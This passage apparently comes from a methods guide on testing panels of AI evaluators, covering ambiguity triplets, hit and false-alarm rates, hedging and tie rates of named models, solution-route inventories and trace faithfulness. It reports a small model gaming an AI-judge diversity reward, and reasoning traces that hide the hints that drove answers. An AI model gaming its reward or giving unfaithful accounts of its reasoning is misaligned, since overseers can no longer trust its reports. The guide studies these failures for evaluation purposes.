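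The clear items should closely resemble the ambiguous ones. If the ambiguous items all contain pronouns and the clear ones are all sums, an evaluator could get a perfect score by flagging every pronoun.

### Triplets

Two earlier papers matched ambiguous items with clarified versions. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task of finding every plausible answer to a question and rewriting the question to fit each one. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) took a similar approach to 1,645 sentence pairs, about a third of them ambiguous. For example, "John and Anna are married" may or may not mean married to each other. Nine crowdworkers split five to four on whether it contradicts "John and Anna are not a couple", but all nine chose contradiction once the first sentence said "married to each other". Across the ambiguous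 pairs, rewriting raised agreement among annotators from a kappa of 0.12 to 0.67.

A triplet for testing evaluators consists of one ambiguous item and two minimally edited versions, each with one clear answer. In one such triplet, each edit changes one name, and the question is always whose flight had been cancelled.

| Sentence | Sensitive evaluator | Blanket hedger | Overconfident evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
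| Tom told Raj that his flight had been cancelled. | Tom's or Raj's | It depends | Raj's |
| Tom told Maria that his flight had been cancelled. | Tom's | It depends | Tom's |
| Maria told Raj that his flight had been cancelled. | Raj's | It depends | Raj's |

The clear sentences separate the sensitive evaluator from the hedger, and the ambiguous sentence separates it from the overconfident one, so the triplet needs both kinds. Without the second clear version, an evaluator that always names the speaker would pass.

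The readings also have to be real alternatives. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) keeps an ambiguous question only if no reading is overwhelmingly dominant and the readings lead to different answers.

Only the ambiguous sentence names two men, so an evaluator could flag it for that reason alone. The set therefore needs some clear sentences that also name two men, such as "Tom told Raj, 'My flight has been cancelled.'" In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked their matched questions for giveaways by training a simple classifier on the wording. The classifier did no better than chance on new situations.

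### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and d′

The hit rate H is the share of ambiguous items that an evaluator flags as ambiguous, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of clear items it flags. Accuracy is a poor summary, because two thirds of the items in a set of triplets are clear, so an evaluator that never flags anything scores 67%. The simplest alternative is H − F, which is zero for any evaluator that flags both kinds of item at the same rate.

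Signal-detection theory offers another measure. It assumes that each item produces some internal amount of evidence for ambiguity, and that the evaluator flags the item when this exceeds a threshold. Two numbers then describe the evaluator:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average ambiguous item and the average clear one. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, which is negative for an evaluator that flags readily and positive for one that flags sparingly.

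| Evaluator | H | F | H − F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedger | 95% | 90% | 0.05 | 1.645 − 1.282 = 0.36 | −1.46 |
| Sensitive | 70% | 10% | 0.60 | 0.524 + 1.282 = 1.81 | 0.38 |

A test made only of ambiguous items would rank the hedger first, because it flags 95% of them and the sensitive evaluator flags 70%. Hedgers would also agree with each other more often, even though they can barely detect ambiguity. If evaluators flag independently at these rates within each kind of item, two hedgers agree on 90.5% of ambiguous items (0.95² + 0.05²), while two sensitive evaluators agree on 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). Both pairs agree on 82% of clear items.

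With 50 triplets, the 95% confidence interval for the hedger's H − F runs from about −0.03 to 0.13, so the tester couldn't rule out that the hedger has no sensitivity to ambiguity. If H or F is exactly 0% or 100%, d′ is infinite. A common fix is to add half a flag to the count and one item to the total.

Some models also favor a particular answer word, whatever the question. Dong and colleagues asked whether using a tool was wise and then reversed the question, so that "No" meant using it. For four of the 16 models they tested this way, most of the apparent reluctance to act came from a preference for saying "No". A tester can guard against this by asking "Is this ambiguous?" about half the items and "Does this have one clear answer?" about the rest.

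### Scoring lists of answers

A response set that lists every option is also a hedge, and it gets full marks if the score depends only on coverage, meaning whether the set contains the right answer.

Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification*, analyse scores that shrink as the set grows. A set of size s scores g(s) if it contains the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an item has four options and two equally likely readings, and the right answer is the one its writer had in mind. The expected scores are:

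| Answers listed | Coverage only, g = 1 | g = 1/s | g = 1.6/s − 0.6/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both readings | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| All four options | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Dividing by the size of the set is too harsh, because listing both readings never scores higher on average than guessing one. The last formula makes listing both the best choice here. It also discourages hedging on clear items, since an evaluator that is 90% sure of one answer expects a score of 0.90 for giving that answer alone and at most 0.65 for adding a second.

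Alternatively, the tester can ask an evaluator for the probability that an item is ambiguous and score the answer with a proper scoring rule, under which it does best on average by stating the probability it believes. One such rule is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the item is ambiguous, 0 if not), where lower is better. An evaluator that always says 100% averages 0.67 per item in a triplet, and one that always says 0% averages 0.33. One that says 90% for the ambiguous item and 10% for the two clear ones averages 0.01.

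Developers can build a similar penalty into training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. An answer given with confidence p scores p − λ(1 − p) on average, so answering scores better than "I don't know" only when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ), or 75% if λ is 3.

Stating a confidence threshold in the prompt may not be enough to make a model follow it. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made open models abstain more often, but in one format abstention fell by 5.5 percentage points. The format provided for abstaining had a much larger effect than the threshold did.

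### Empty and informative hedges

"It's ambiguous" may come from careful reading or from habit. An informative hedge includes the possible readings, the answer under each, and what would settle the matter. For the sentence about Tom and Raj, it might be, "If 'his' refers to Tom, it was Tom's flight, and if it refers to Raj, it was Raj's. The name on the booking would settle it." A tester can give one point for each of the three parts.

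The tester should also count the readings an evaluator invents for clear items, because a fluent model can produce a second reading of almost anything. People can also accept too many readings. Liu and colleagues mixed true readings with loose paraphrases, and crowdworkers accepted 96.7% of the true readings and 46.7% of the paraphrases as possible readings, though some of the paraphrases may have been accurate.

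Clarifying questions can be uninformative too. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) contrasts generic requests for more context with questions that ask the user to choose between concrete readings. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted to clarify either asked about every query or asked vague questions. Their training method therefore uses two rewards, one based on whether the query was ambiguous and the other on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. A tester can apply the second idea by answering the evaluator's question in two different ways and checking whether its verdict changes.

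### How much current models hedge

Three matched tests from late 2026 give both rates. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each with and without its subject named. A question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) covers dialogues in which a model must work out which object a person means and may ask first. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. In a second version, they replaced the right answer with a wrong one, making abstention correct.

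In this table, H is how often a model asked or abstained when it should have, and F is how often it did so when it shouldn't have.

| Model and test | H | F | H − F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models (Sadi and colleagues) | 33.7% | 1.7% | 0.32 | 1.70 |
| Untrained model (*When to Ask, When to Answer*) | 25.4% | 45.5% | −0.20 | −0.55 |
| ChatGPT Astra (Wilcox and colleagues) | 74.1% | 63.0% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
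| Claude Fable 5.1 (Wilcox and colleagues) | 46.9% | 36.1% | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol (Wilcox and colleagues) | 2.1% | 0.2% | 0.02 | 0.84 |

The five open-weight models hedged too little. Their d′ is close to that of the sensitive evaluator above, so the main problem seems to be a bias against asking. Subtler ambiguity would probably lower d′, though, because a question about "this chief" that never identifies the chief is easy to spot as incomplete. When the models answered an incomplete question, they stated an assumption or noted the missing context only 5.7% of the time. Their wrong answers contained hedging words about as often when the question was incomplete (27.3%) as when it was complete (22.3%).

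The untrained dialogue model asked for clarification more often when the reference was clear than when it was ambiguous, so it hedged too much in the clear cases and too little in the ambiguous ones.

ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63% of the Arctic questions that had a right answer available. Some of those abstentions were reasonable rather than blanket hedging, because abstaining is sensible when a model hasn't learned an obscure finding. To separate ignorance from hedging, the tester should use clear items that the evaluator answers correctly when it cannot abstain. Experts had not checked the Arctic questions, so some options marked wrong may be right.

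ChatGPT 5.6 Sol almost never abstained, yet it has the highest d′ of the three models from that test. Its false-alarm rate comes from about one abstention in 582 responses, and two more would have lowered d′ to about 0.5. When a rate is this close to zero, the tester should report the counts and give more weight to H − F.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) provides further evidence of too little hedging. When the right answer was missing, Gemini 3.8 Flash still answered 17% to 54% of questions, depending on the benchmark, and the Qwen models answered at least 90%.

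The same model can see too much ambiguity in one task and act on too little in another. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models, up to GPT-4.1, on questions from the AmbigQA dataset. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones but also wrongly flagged many clear ones. When simply asked to answer, they typically gave a direct answer more than 95% of the time, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of ambiguous questions. A tester should therefore measure hedging in the format the evaluators will use.

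The kind of ambiguity also matters. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Martell and colleagues (2026) removed one essential detail from data-science tasks. One original task was to predict the "count" column in bike-rental data. The edited version had two plausible columns, val_1 and val_2, and the instruction was to "predict value". When they were not invited to ask questions, five AI agents chose the wrong column on 39–63% of such tasks and almost never told the user about the ambiguity.

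When models could ask one question and the prompt discouraged needless ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked on 94% of the tasks with an ambiguous column and on none of the clear ones. But GPT-5.4, under the same kind of prompt, never asked when the missing detail was how the predictions would be scored. More permissive prompts led to more needless questions, many of them empty. On the column tasks, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's needless questions were about style preferences. A good score on one kind of ambiguity may not carry over to another, so testers should report each kind separately.

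### Ties between two answers

A judge that compares two answers can hedge by declaring a tie. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) studied judges that favour answers with citations. In one set, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time when both answers had the same content. Stricter instructions to ignore citations removed this bias, which would have looked like a success on a test made only of equivalent pairs.

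Zhao and colleagues also used 100 pairs in which one answer left out part of the supporting evidence. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of them. Under a prompt that put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared a tie 28.5% of the time. Under the strictest prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the better answer only 2% of the time and nearly always declared a tie. That prompt was a deliberate stress test, but it shows how a developer could cause blanket hedging across a panel by giving every judge the same instruction.

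The judges' accuracy recovered when a model first removed the citation formatting from both answers but kept the evidence. The three commercial judges then chose the better answer 97–100% of the time, at more than five times the cost.

Ties can also arise when a judge has not found two answers equally good. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), 67% of pairs tied when the judge scored each answer separately, but only 3.9% tied when it compared them directly. Where the scores had tied but one answer was better, direct comparison picked the better answer 78.5% of the time, so much of the tying came from a coarse scale. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) counts a tie whenever a judge's preference flips after the two texts swap places, which happened in roughly 24% to 45% of cases. A tester should check for both causes before interpreting ties as "both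 acceptable".

### How training changes hedging

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets of questions that models should and shouldn't answer into *AbstentionBench*. They compared two reasoning models with the chat models those models were built from, and found that reasoning training reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average. They also tested checkpoints from each stage of training in another model family. Abstention generally improved during training on example responses and human preferences, then fell during training on problems with checkable answers.

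The reasoning models often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their traces. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models can internally detect that a problem is unsolvable but fail to report it. These models date from early 2025 or before, and later ones may differ. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped, with little increase in needless abstention.

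Training can also change how readily a model hedges without making it better at detecting ambiguity. Dong and colleagues studied a related decision, whether to use a tool. For example, a model had to decide whether to run a humidifier in a room that was either very dry or dangerously wet. They shifted the internal activity of copies of four models towards acting, then trained the original models to imitate those copies. The trained models acted more readily, with no significant change in their ability to tell when they should. Training on the correct answers improved that ability and also moved the threshold for acting.

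Training a panel to be more cautious could make its members agree more often that ambiguous items are ambiguous. If the false-alarm rate (F) has risen along with the hit rate (H) and sensitivity (d′) hasn't changed, the training has only lowered their thresholds for calling an item ambiguous.

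## Comparing reasoning on problems with several valid solution routes

A maths problem with one right answer leaves evaluators little room to hedge, but they can still choose among methods if several sound ones lead to that answer. In one such problem, from a 2019 American school competition, a child has two red cubes, three blue cubes and four green cubes, and builds towers eight cubes high, leaving one cube out. The task is to find how many different towers the child can build.

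The answer is 1,260, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: Evaluating Strategy Diversity in LLM Mathematical Reasoning*, give two routes to it. One is to treat each colour of left-out cube as a separate case:

- red left out: 8!/(1! × 3! × 4!) = 280
- blue left out: 8!/(2! × 2! × 4!) = 420
- green left out: 8!/(2! × 3! × 3!) = 560

Here 8! means 8 × 7 × … × 1, the number of ways to order eight distinct cubes. Dividing by the other factorials removes duplicate orders, which differ only by swapping cubes of the same colour. The three cases add up to 1,260.

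The other, shorter route matches each eight-cube tower with the nine-cube tower made by putting the left-out cube on top. Taking the top cube off reverses this, so the number of eight-cube towers equals the number of nine-cube towers, which is 9!/(2! × 3! × 4!) = 1,260.

### What the choice of route can show

Suppose two evaluators both answer 1,260, one by working through cases and the other by using the shortcut. If either had made a mistake, in one of the cases or in applying the shortcut, their answers would probably have differed. Their agreement is therefore better evidence for the answer than agreement between two evaluators that took the same route and could have made the same mistake.

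In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that mistakes overlap less between solution approaches than within one. They had three fairly weak language models solve maths problems by several prescribed approaches, and compared sets of solutions that were the same size but covered different numbers of approaches. Methods such as majority voting did better when the set covered more approaches. The individual solutions were equally accurate on average, so the improvement must have come from less overlap in their mistakes. Each set came from a single model, so the experiment doesn't show how much a panel of different models would gain.

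The choice of route is also evidence about the evaluators, as matching answers to an open item are. Two independent solvers that each choose between two routes with equal probability would match on at least 18 of 20 problems about once in 5,000 trials, so a pair that matches this often probably shares a disposition.

Both routes are sound, so that disposition isn't an error, but the tester can use it to choose which edit to try. Suppose the towers are seven cubes high, so that two cubes are left over. The shortcut now fails because two leftover cubes of different colours can go on top in either order, so it counts the tower beneath them twice. The right answer is 805, but an evaluator that applies the shortcut by rote will still answer 1,260. If two evaluators that used the shortcut on the original problem both do this, the tester has found a shared error.

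### Building an inventory of routes

To say which route an evaluator took, a tester needs a list of the routes available. Yang and colleagues built one and used it as follows:

1. They chose 80 problems from the AMC 10, AMC 12 and AIME, a series of American school competitions, leaving out problems that depend on a diagram. Some had only one published solution, which let the researchers see whether models would find another.
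2. They collected people's solutions from the website Art of Problem Solving and grouped them by the decisive step in the argument. This gave 217 strategies, or 2.7 per problem. The groups are specific to each problem, since splitting into cases can be the main idea in one problem and a detail in another.
3. They asked four models for one solution to each problem and, in a separate request, for several distinct solutions.
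4. For each solution, they recorded which strategy it used, whether the reasoning was valid and whether the answer was right. These need separate labels because bad reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer.

| Model | Right answer when asked for one solution | Human strategies recovered when asked for several |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 59.9% |
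| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 46.1% |
| All four combined | not applicable | 80.6% |

The models differ far more in the routes they list than in their accuracy, so the routes can distinguish evaluators that the answers can't.

All four models missed the same 42 of the 217 strategies, whereas they would have all missed only about 6 if their misses had been independent. Similar training doesn't explain all of the excess, because some strategies are obscure and any solver would tend to overlook them. The gaps were largest in geometry, where the four models together recovered 72% of the strategies, compared with 97% in algebra.

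Those 42 strategies could make useful test items. A tester could show a panel a correct solution that uses one of them and ask whether it is valid. If every evaluator rejects it, the panel may have a blind spot for unfamiliar methods. The tester would also need some flawed solutions that use the same strategies, or a panel that accepts everything would pass.

Yang and colleagues conclude that models have less strategic flexibility than people, but their comparison favours the people. The 217 strategies come from a community of enthusiasts, while each model had one attempt per problem. When they repeated the request on 20 problems with 55 known strategies, DeepSeek's total rose from 28 to 36 after one extra run and GPT's from 28 to 34. Later gains were smaller, and after three runs even Gemini had recovered only 39. If a route is missing from a single run's list, that is weak evidence that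 the model can't find it.

The models also found 50 valid strategies that were not in the inventory, so a tester needs to label each new route separately. Otherwise, two evaluators that took different unlisted routes could both be labeled "other" and appear to match.

The competition problems and their solutions are public, so they may be in the models' training data. A model could then reproduce several published solutions without being able to devise any of them, and two evaluators could match because they had memorised the same solutions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that prior exposure could have inflated both accuracy and the recovery of common strategies.

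### Where one strategy ends and another begins

The boundaries between strategies are partly a matter of judgement. For the tower problem, GPT-5.4 offered a solution that starts with all 3⁸ = 6,561 ways to colour eight cubes and subtracts those that use too many of some colour. The coding treats this as a version of the case route, but a mathematician could reasonably call it a different strategy.

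Evaluators will seem more varied the more finely their strategies are grouped. Yang and colleagues revised a few of their strategy groups after seeing the models' solutions. Anyone testing a panel should settle the groups before seeing the evaluators' solutions, or at least hide which evaluator wrote each solution from the person revising the groups.

Two AI models, GPT-5.4 and a smaller Gemini model, did most of the labelling. They disagreed about at least one label on 184 of 924 solutions, and people settled those disagreements. People also reviewed 261 strategy labels on which the two models had agreed and chose the same label for 84.7% of them, so about one in seven of these agreed labels was open to dispute. GPT-5.4 also labelled some of its own solutions.

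In one of the published coding examples, the solution finds the area of a hexagon by cutting it into triangles and adding their areas. Both AI coders labeled it "geometric transformation", and the final coding kept that label, although the solution doesn't transform anything. It seems to fit the inventory's category for cutting a figure into standard shapes much better. A tester who relies on AI coders can therefore run into the same kind of shared error that the test is meant to detect.

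### What a model can do and what it does by default

Asking a model for several solutions shows what it can do, but not which route it takes when nobody asks for variety. The route it takes unprompted matters more for a panel, because in practice an evaluator usually solves a problem once. The request can also change performance. Claude's accuracy fell from 95% to 86% when it had to give several solutions, even though one right answer was enough to count.

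A tester can find a model's default route by asking for a single solution many times and counting how often each route appears. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) reports a similar measurement on logic puzzles with many valid solutions, though it compares final solutions rather than routes. Six models each received the same request 32 times, and each model's most frequent valid solution counted as its default. On one set of puzzles, two models had the same default 66–95% of the time, depending on the pair, compared with about 39% if one of them had chosen at random among the valid solutions. On another set, the range was 63–91%, compared with about 30% by chance.

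Relabelling the puzzle values shifted both models to the same new default solution on 64–75% of problems, while reversing the order of the facts did so on only 13–17%. This suggests that the models share a tendency tied to the labels, such as trying the values in the same order. People may well share this tendency, so here too a human baseline would be a better null than random choice.

### Deciding whether two solutions share an approach

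An inventory takes a lot of expert work, so a tester might prefer to compare solutions directly. Lee and colleagues define the comparison by saying that two correct solutions take different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of three respects:

- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
- how the solution sets up the problem, such as defining a new function or substituting directly
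- the point of view, such as using coordinates or reasoning about the shapes themselves

Seventeen annotators with technical degrees applied this definition to 80 pairs of solutions, with two annotators per pair. They agreed on 64 pairs, and the researchers settled the other 16.

Simple measures of text similarity matched these labels poorly. Lee and colleagues tried word overlap, which counts shared short sequences of words, and embedding similarity. In one example, two solutions applied the same test to a quadratic equation but used different algebra, while a third used another idea but had similar notation. Both measures rated the two solutions that shared an approach as less similar than a pair with different approaches.

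One cause is shared set-up text. Every solution to the tower problem will probably mention the cubes, the colours and the height, and end with 1,260, whichever route it takes. In the annotated problems, the median overlap in individual words between correct solutions was 61%. On problems with more overlap than that, both measures were much worse at detecting a change of approach.

Paraphrase causes the opposite error. When the researchers rewrote solutions without changing the approach, for example by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0, pairs with the same approach ended up further apart than pairs with different approaches. Evaluators from different developers may write quite differently, so a tester using these measures could easily mistake a difference in style for independence.

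*Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) proposes a measure that summarises each step of a solution and compares the summaries, so that a longer version of the same argument still counts as similar. Lee and colleagues tested it alongside four simpler measures. All five could usually distinguish a set of solutions with one approach from a set with two, but were much less reliable at distinguishing two approaches from three.

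The alternative was an AI judge, GPT-5.2, which sorted the solutions to each problem into groups by approach. It matched the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs, and differed on only two of the 64 pairs where the annotators had agreed. So it must have differed from the researchers' decision on 10 of the 16 disputed pairs, which is no better than guessing. A tester can reasonably use such a judge for clear cases, but borderline pairs are better given to people or left undecided.

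### What happened when the judge became a training reward

Lee and colleagues also tried using an AI judge to train a model to vary its approaches. They rewarded a small Qwen model for correct solutions, with a larger reward when few of its other solutions to the same problem used the same approach. A larger Qwen model judged the approaches during training, and GPT-5.2, which took no part in training, judged them separately.

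| Model | Distinct approaches in 16 correct solutions, by the training judge | By GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Trained for correctness only | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Trained for correctness and varied approaches | 1.66 | 1.43 |

During training, the number of approaches fell by 18% according to the training judge but by 38% according to GPT-5.2. By GPT-5.2's count, rewarding variety left the model with fewer approaches than training for correctness alone did. The model had apparently learned to write solutions that the training judge would count as different even though they used the same approach. The experiment used one small model, so larger models may respond differently.

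An earlier result looks more encouraging. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for answers that a trained classifier labelled as different in meaning. On competition maths, this raised the chance that a single attempt was right and that at least one of many was. But they didn't have an independent judge count the approaches, and success over many attempts is a poor measure of how many approaches a model uses. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the model rewarded for variety solved slightly more problems within 32 attempts than the one trained for correctness alone (65.0% against 64.4%), while using fewer approaches.

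If a developer has trained an evaluator to produce varied reasoning, a tester should measure that variety with a judge that was not used in the training.

### Aligning traces step by step

Two evaluators can take the same approach and still differ in the steps they write down. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, compared traces at this level. They studied the same model answering the same question in different languages, not different models, but the method needs only the text of the traces. It produces three measures:

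- Structural similarity matches each step in one trace with the most similar step in the other, in both directions, and combines the average scores. It is high when each trace covers what the other covers, in any order.
- Order similarity checks whether the matched steps come in the same sequence. It runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for the same order.
- Whole-text similarity turns each response into a single embedding and compares the two embeddings.

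Suppose two evaluators both solve the tower problem by cases. One works through red, blue and green, the other works through green, blue and red, and both add up at the end. Structural similarity is close to 1, because every step has a counterpart. Of the six pairs of steps, three are in the same order and three are reversed, so order similarity is 0. Whole-text similarity is probably high, but it would also be fairly high between either of these solutions and one that uses the shortcut, which mentions the same cubes and the same answer.

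Sun and colleagues tested six models in seven languages on three sets of questions, and kept only pairs of traces that both reached the right answer. Of the pairs in the top quarter on whole-text similarity, 52–67% were not in the top quarter on structural similarity. The figure would be 75% if the two measures were unrelated, so whole-text similarity tells us only a little about the steps. The mismatch also occurs without translation. When two of the models answered an English question and an English paraphrase of it, the figure was still 41–60%.

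Step-by-step structural similarity also matched human judgements better than whole-text similarity did. Bilingual annotators rated how equivalent the reasoning was in 60 English–Chinese and 60 English–Spanish pairs. Their ratings correlated with structural similarity at 0.37 for the Chinese pairs and 0.44 for the Spanish pairs, and with whole-text similarity at about zero. These correlations are modest and come from one model's traces, so the measure is better suited to choosing which pairs people read than to replacing human readers.

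Sun and colleagues compared 225 pairs of evaluators' traces that shared a wrong answer with 11,176 that shared the right one, and found lower structural similarity in the pairs that shared a wrong answer. The quarter of pairs with the least similar steps contained 44% of the shared errors. Hard questions explain most of this difference, since they produce both more varied traces and more errors. Among questions of similar difficulty, the difference was small and could have been chance.

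Low similarity is therefore a reason to look at a pair first, but only about 3.5% of the pairs in the least similar quarter were wrong. Higher similarity doesn't rule out a shared error, since more than half of the shared errors were in the other three quarters.

### How well people agree about reasoning

All these measures must be checked against human labels, and people can disagree widely about how a trace reasons. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) had two annotators label 68 traces as formal, everyday, mixed or undetermined. Half came from a model trained to reason at length and half from an ordinary model built on the same base. Agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.29 for the reasoning model's traces and 0.15 for the ordinary model's.

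One trace was about whether "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle" implies "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle or incinerate it at home". It included the logical rule that P implies "P or Q", but its final answer was that the implication fails because burning plastic is harmful. One annotator called this everyday reasoning and the other called it mixed. The annotators may well have noticed the same features and weighed them differently.

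The annotators also recorded whether each trace contained explicit logical language, appeals to ordinary interpretation, and expressions of uncertainty. When Ozeki and colleagues rebuilt the labels from these simpler observations, agreement on the reasoning model's traces rose to 0.48. Agreement on the ordinary model's traces reached only 0.19, so rebuilding the labels helped much less when the reasoning was vague.

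By contrast, Yang and colleagues' human coders had a kappa of 0.87 when recording which strategies appeared among a problem's solutions. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers first matched the coders' different names for the same strategy. Still, a question such as "Does this solution add up three cases?" is much easier to answer consistently than "What style of reasoning is this?" A tester should ask specific questions about each problem, have two people answer them separately, and report how often they agree before drawing conclusions about a panel.

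### Whether the trace reflects how the evaluator reached its answer

Even a perfect comparison of reasoning traces covers only what the evaluators wrote. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information that the model relied on to reach its answer. If the traces aren't faithful, the same cause may have produced both evaluators' answers even when their written routes differ.

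Suppose a prompt accidentally includes the number 1,260, and two evaluators copy it as their answer. One then writes out the three cases and the other writes out the shortcut. Neither got its answer from the reasoning it wrote out, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, even though the different routes make it look that way.

Researchers test whether a reasoning trace is faithful by putting a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer. Among the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, they count how often the trace mentions the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. Young's own test of 12 open-weight models found rates from 40% to 90%, so faithfulness varies widely between models. The rate also depends on the scoring method. In earlier work on the same responses,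 Young found that three ways of classifying them gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart.

A tester who reads only the explanation in the final answer could miss most of the places where a model acknowledges a hint. By a keyword count, the models in Young's study acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of the answers that followed.

Some reasoning traces don't support the answers given with them. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examines traces from counting tasks and reports that in 434 of 697 wrong responses, the visible reasoning did not lead to the number the model gave. Of 80 correct counts above the models' usual limit, 30 also came with no actual counting in the trace.

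Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step in a model's reasoning trace affected its final answer. They cut the trace off after each step, had the model finish it 50 times, and recorded how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry solution, the model began two steps by questioning whether there had been an error. The first step made no difference, while the second raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to 94%. AI judges that read the traces identified the influential steps better than a simple baseline did, but far less well than the measurements would have allowed.

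With its reasoning mode on, a small Qwen model was more likely than not to reach the right answer from the first step onwards in 61% of responses. This shows that the answer seldom depended on the particular steps in the original trace. Du and colleagues describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins, which goes a little too far because each of the 50 completions could include new reasoning. An evaluator may be able to reach 1,260 by either route and happen to write down only one, which is another reason to collect several traces from each evaluator.

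A tester can check faithfulness directly by changing a step in a trace and letting the evaluator continue. For example, the tester could change 420 to 430 in a trace that solves the tower problem by cases. If the evaluator now answers 1,270, it was relying on that step. If it still answers 1,260, it may have noticed the error or may have been ignoring the step. A correction in the text would suggest that it noticed. A trace can pass this check and still contain wrong reasoning, because it may faithfully record a mistake.

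### Reading answers and approaches together

Once a tester has coded both the answers and the approaches of two evaluators, there are four possible patterns.

| | Same approach | Different approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | Both may be right, or the approach may lead both to the same mistake. Try an edit on which the approach fails. | Fairly good evidence that the answer is right, unless the approaches share a false premise or the traces are unfaithful. |
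| Different answers | At least one evaluator has probably slipped in carrying out the approach. Find the step where the traces part. | At least one approach is unsuitable or contains a slip. Check each approach separately before blaming either. |

When one route is plainly best, a shared approach is only weak evidence of a shared blind spot. If 95% of competent solvers would choose that route, two independent solvers will take the same route about 90% of the time. A match then favours a common source by at most 1.1 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 when two routes are equally popular. Testers should therefore prefer problems on which people divide fairly evenly between routes.

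Different approaches can also rest on the same false assumption. Suppose two evaluators both treat cubes of the same colour as distinguishable. The shortcut gives 9! = 362,880 towers. In the case route, any of the nine cubes can be left out and the rest can be stacked in 8! orders, which also gives 9 × 8! = 362,880. The evaluators have used different approaches, carried them out correctly, and reached the same wrong answer. Before counting two routes as independent support, the tester should list the assumptions behind each and check any they share.

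In everyday problems, evaluators often leave their shared premise unstated. One evaluator may recommend walking to the car wash because it takes a minute, and another because a short drive wastes fuel. Both assume that the car can stay at home, and a tester will notice this only by looking for what both reasoning traces leave out.

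## Writing new problems and altering familiar ones to rule out shared memorisation

Evaluators that have all seen an item before can agree on its answer without solving it. This can happen even when they come from different companies, because developers train on much of the same text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned three models from different providers and measured which book passages each could reproduce. The overlap between two models was 90–97% of the overlap between repeated samples from one model.

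A tester can check for shared memorisation by writing new items and seeing whether the evaluators still agree when there is no answer to remember. The tester can also alter a familiar item so that its usual answer becomes wrong. This shows whether the evaluators are answering the altered problem or the one they remember, and the tester knows in advance which wrong answer they will share if they rely on memory.

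### Matching new items to old ones

A panel that does worse on new items may have memorised the old ones, or the new items may just be harder. The tester therefore needs two sets of equal difficulty and similar style, one that has been public for years and one that nobody has published. The tester should compare accuracy on the two sets, and also how often two evaluators give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Suppose a pair of evaluators produces these results:

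| | 500 old items | 500 new items |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each evaluator | 90% | 84% |
| Items both get wrong | 40 | 60 |
| Same wrong answer on those items | 30 (75%) | 27 (45%) |

The drop in accuracy suggests that the evaluators had memorised some of the right answers to the old items. The drop in the share from 75% to 45% suggests that they had also memorised some of the same wrong answers, perhaps from a faulty answer key that both had seen. If the share had stayed at 75%, the shared mistakes would more likely come from something that also applies to unseen items, such as a heuristic. The tester should compare shares rather than counts, which barely differ here (30 and 27).

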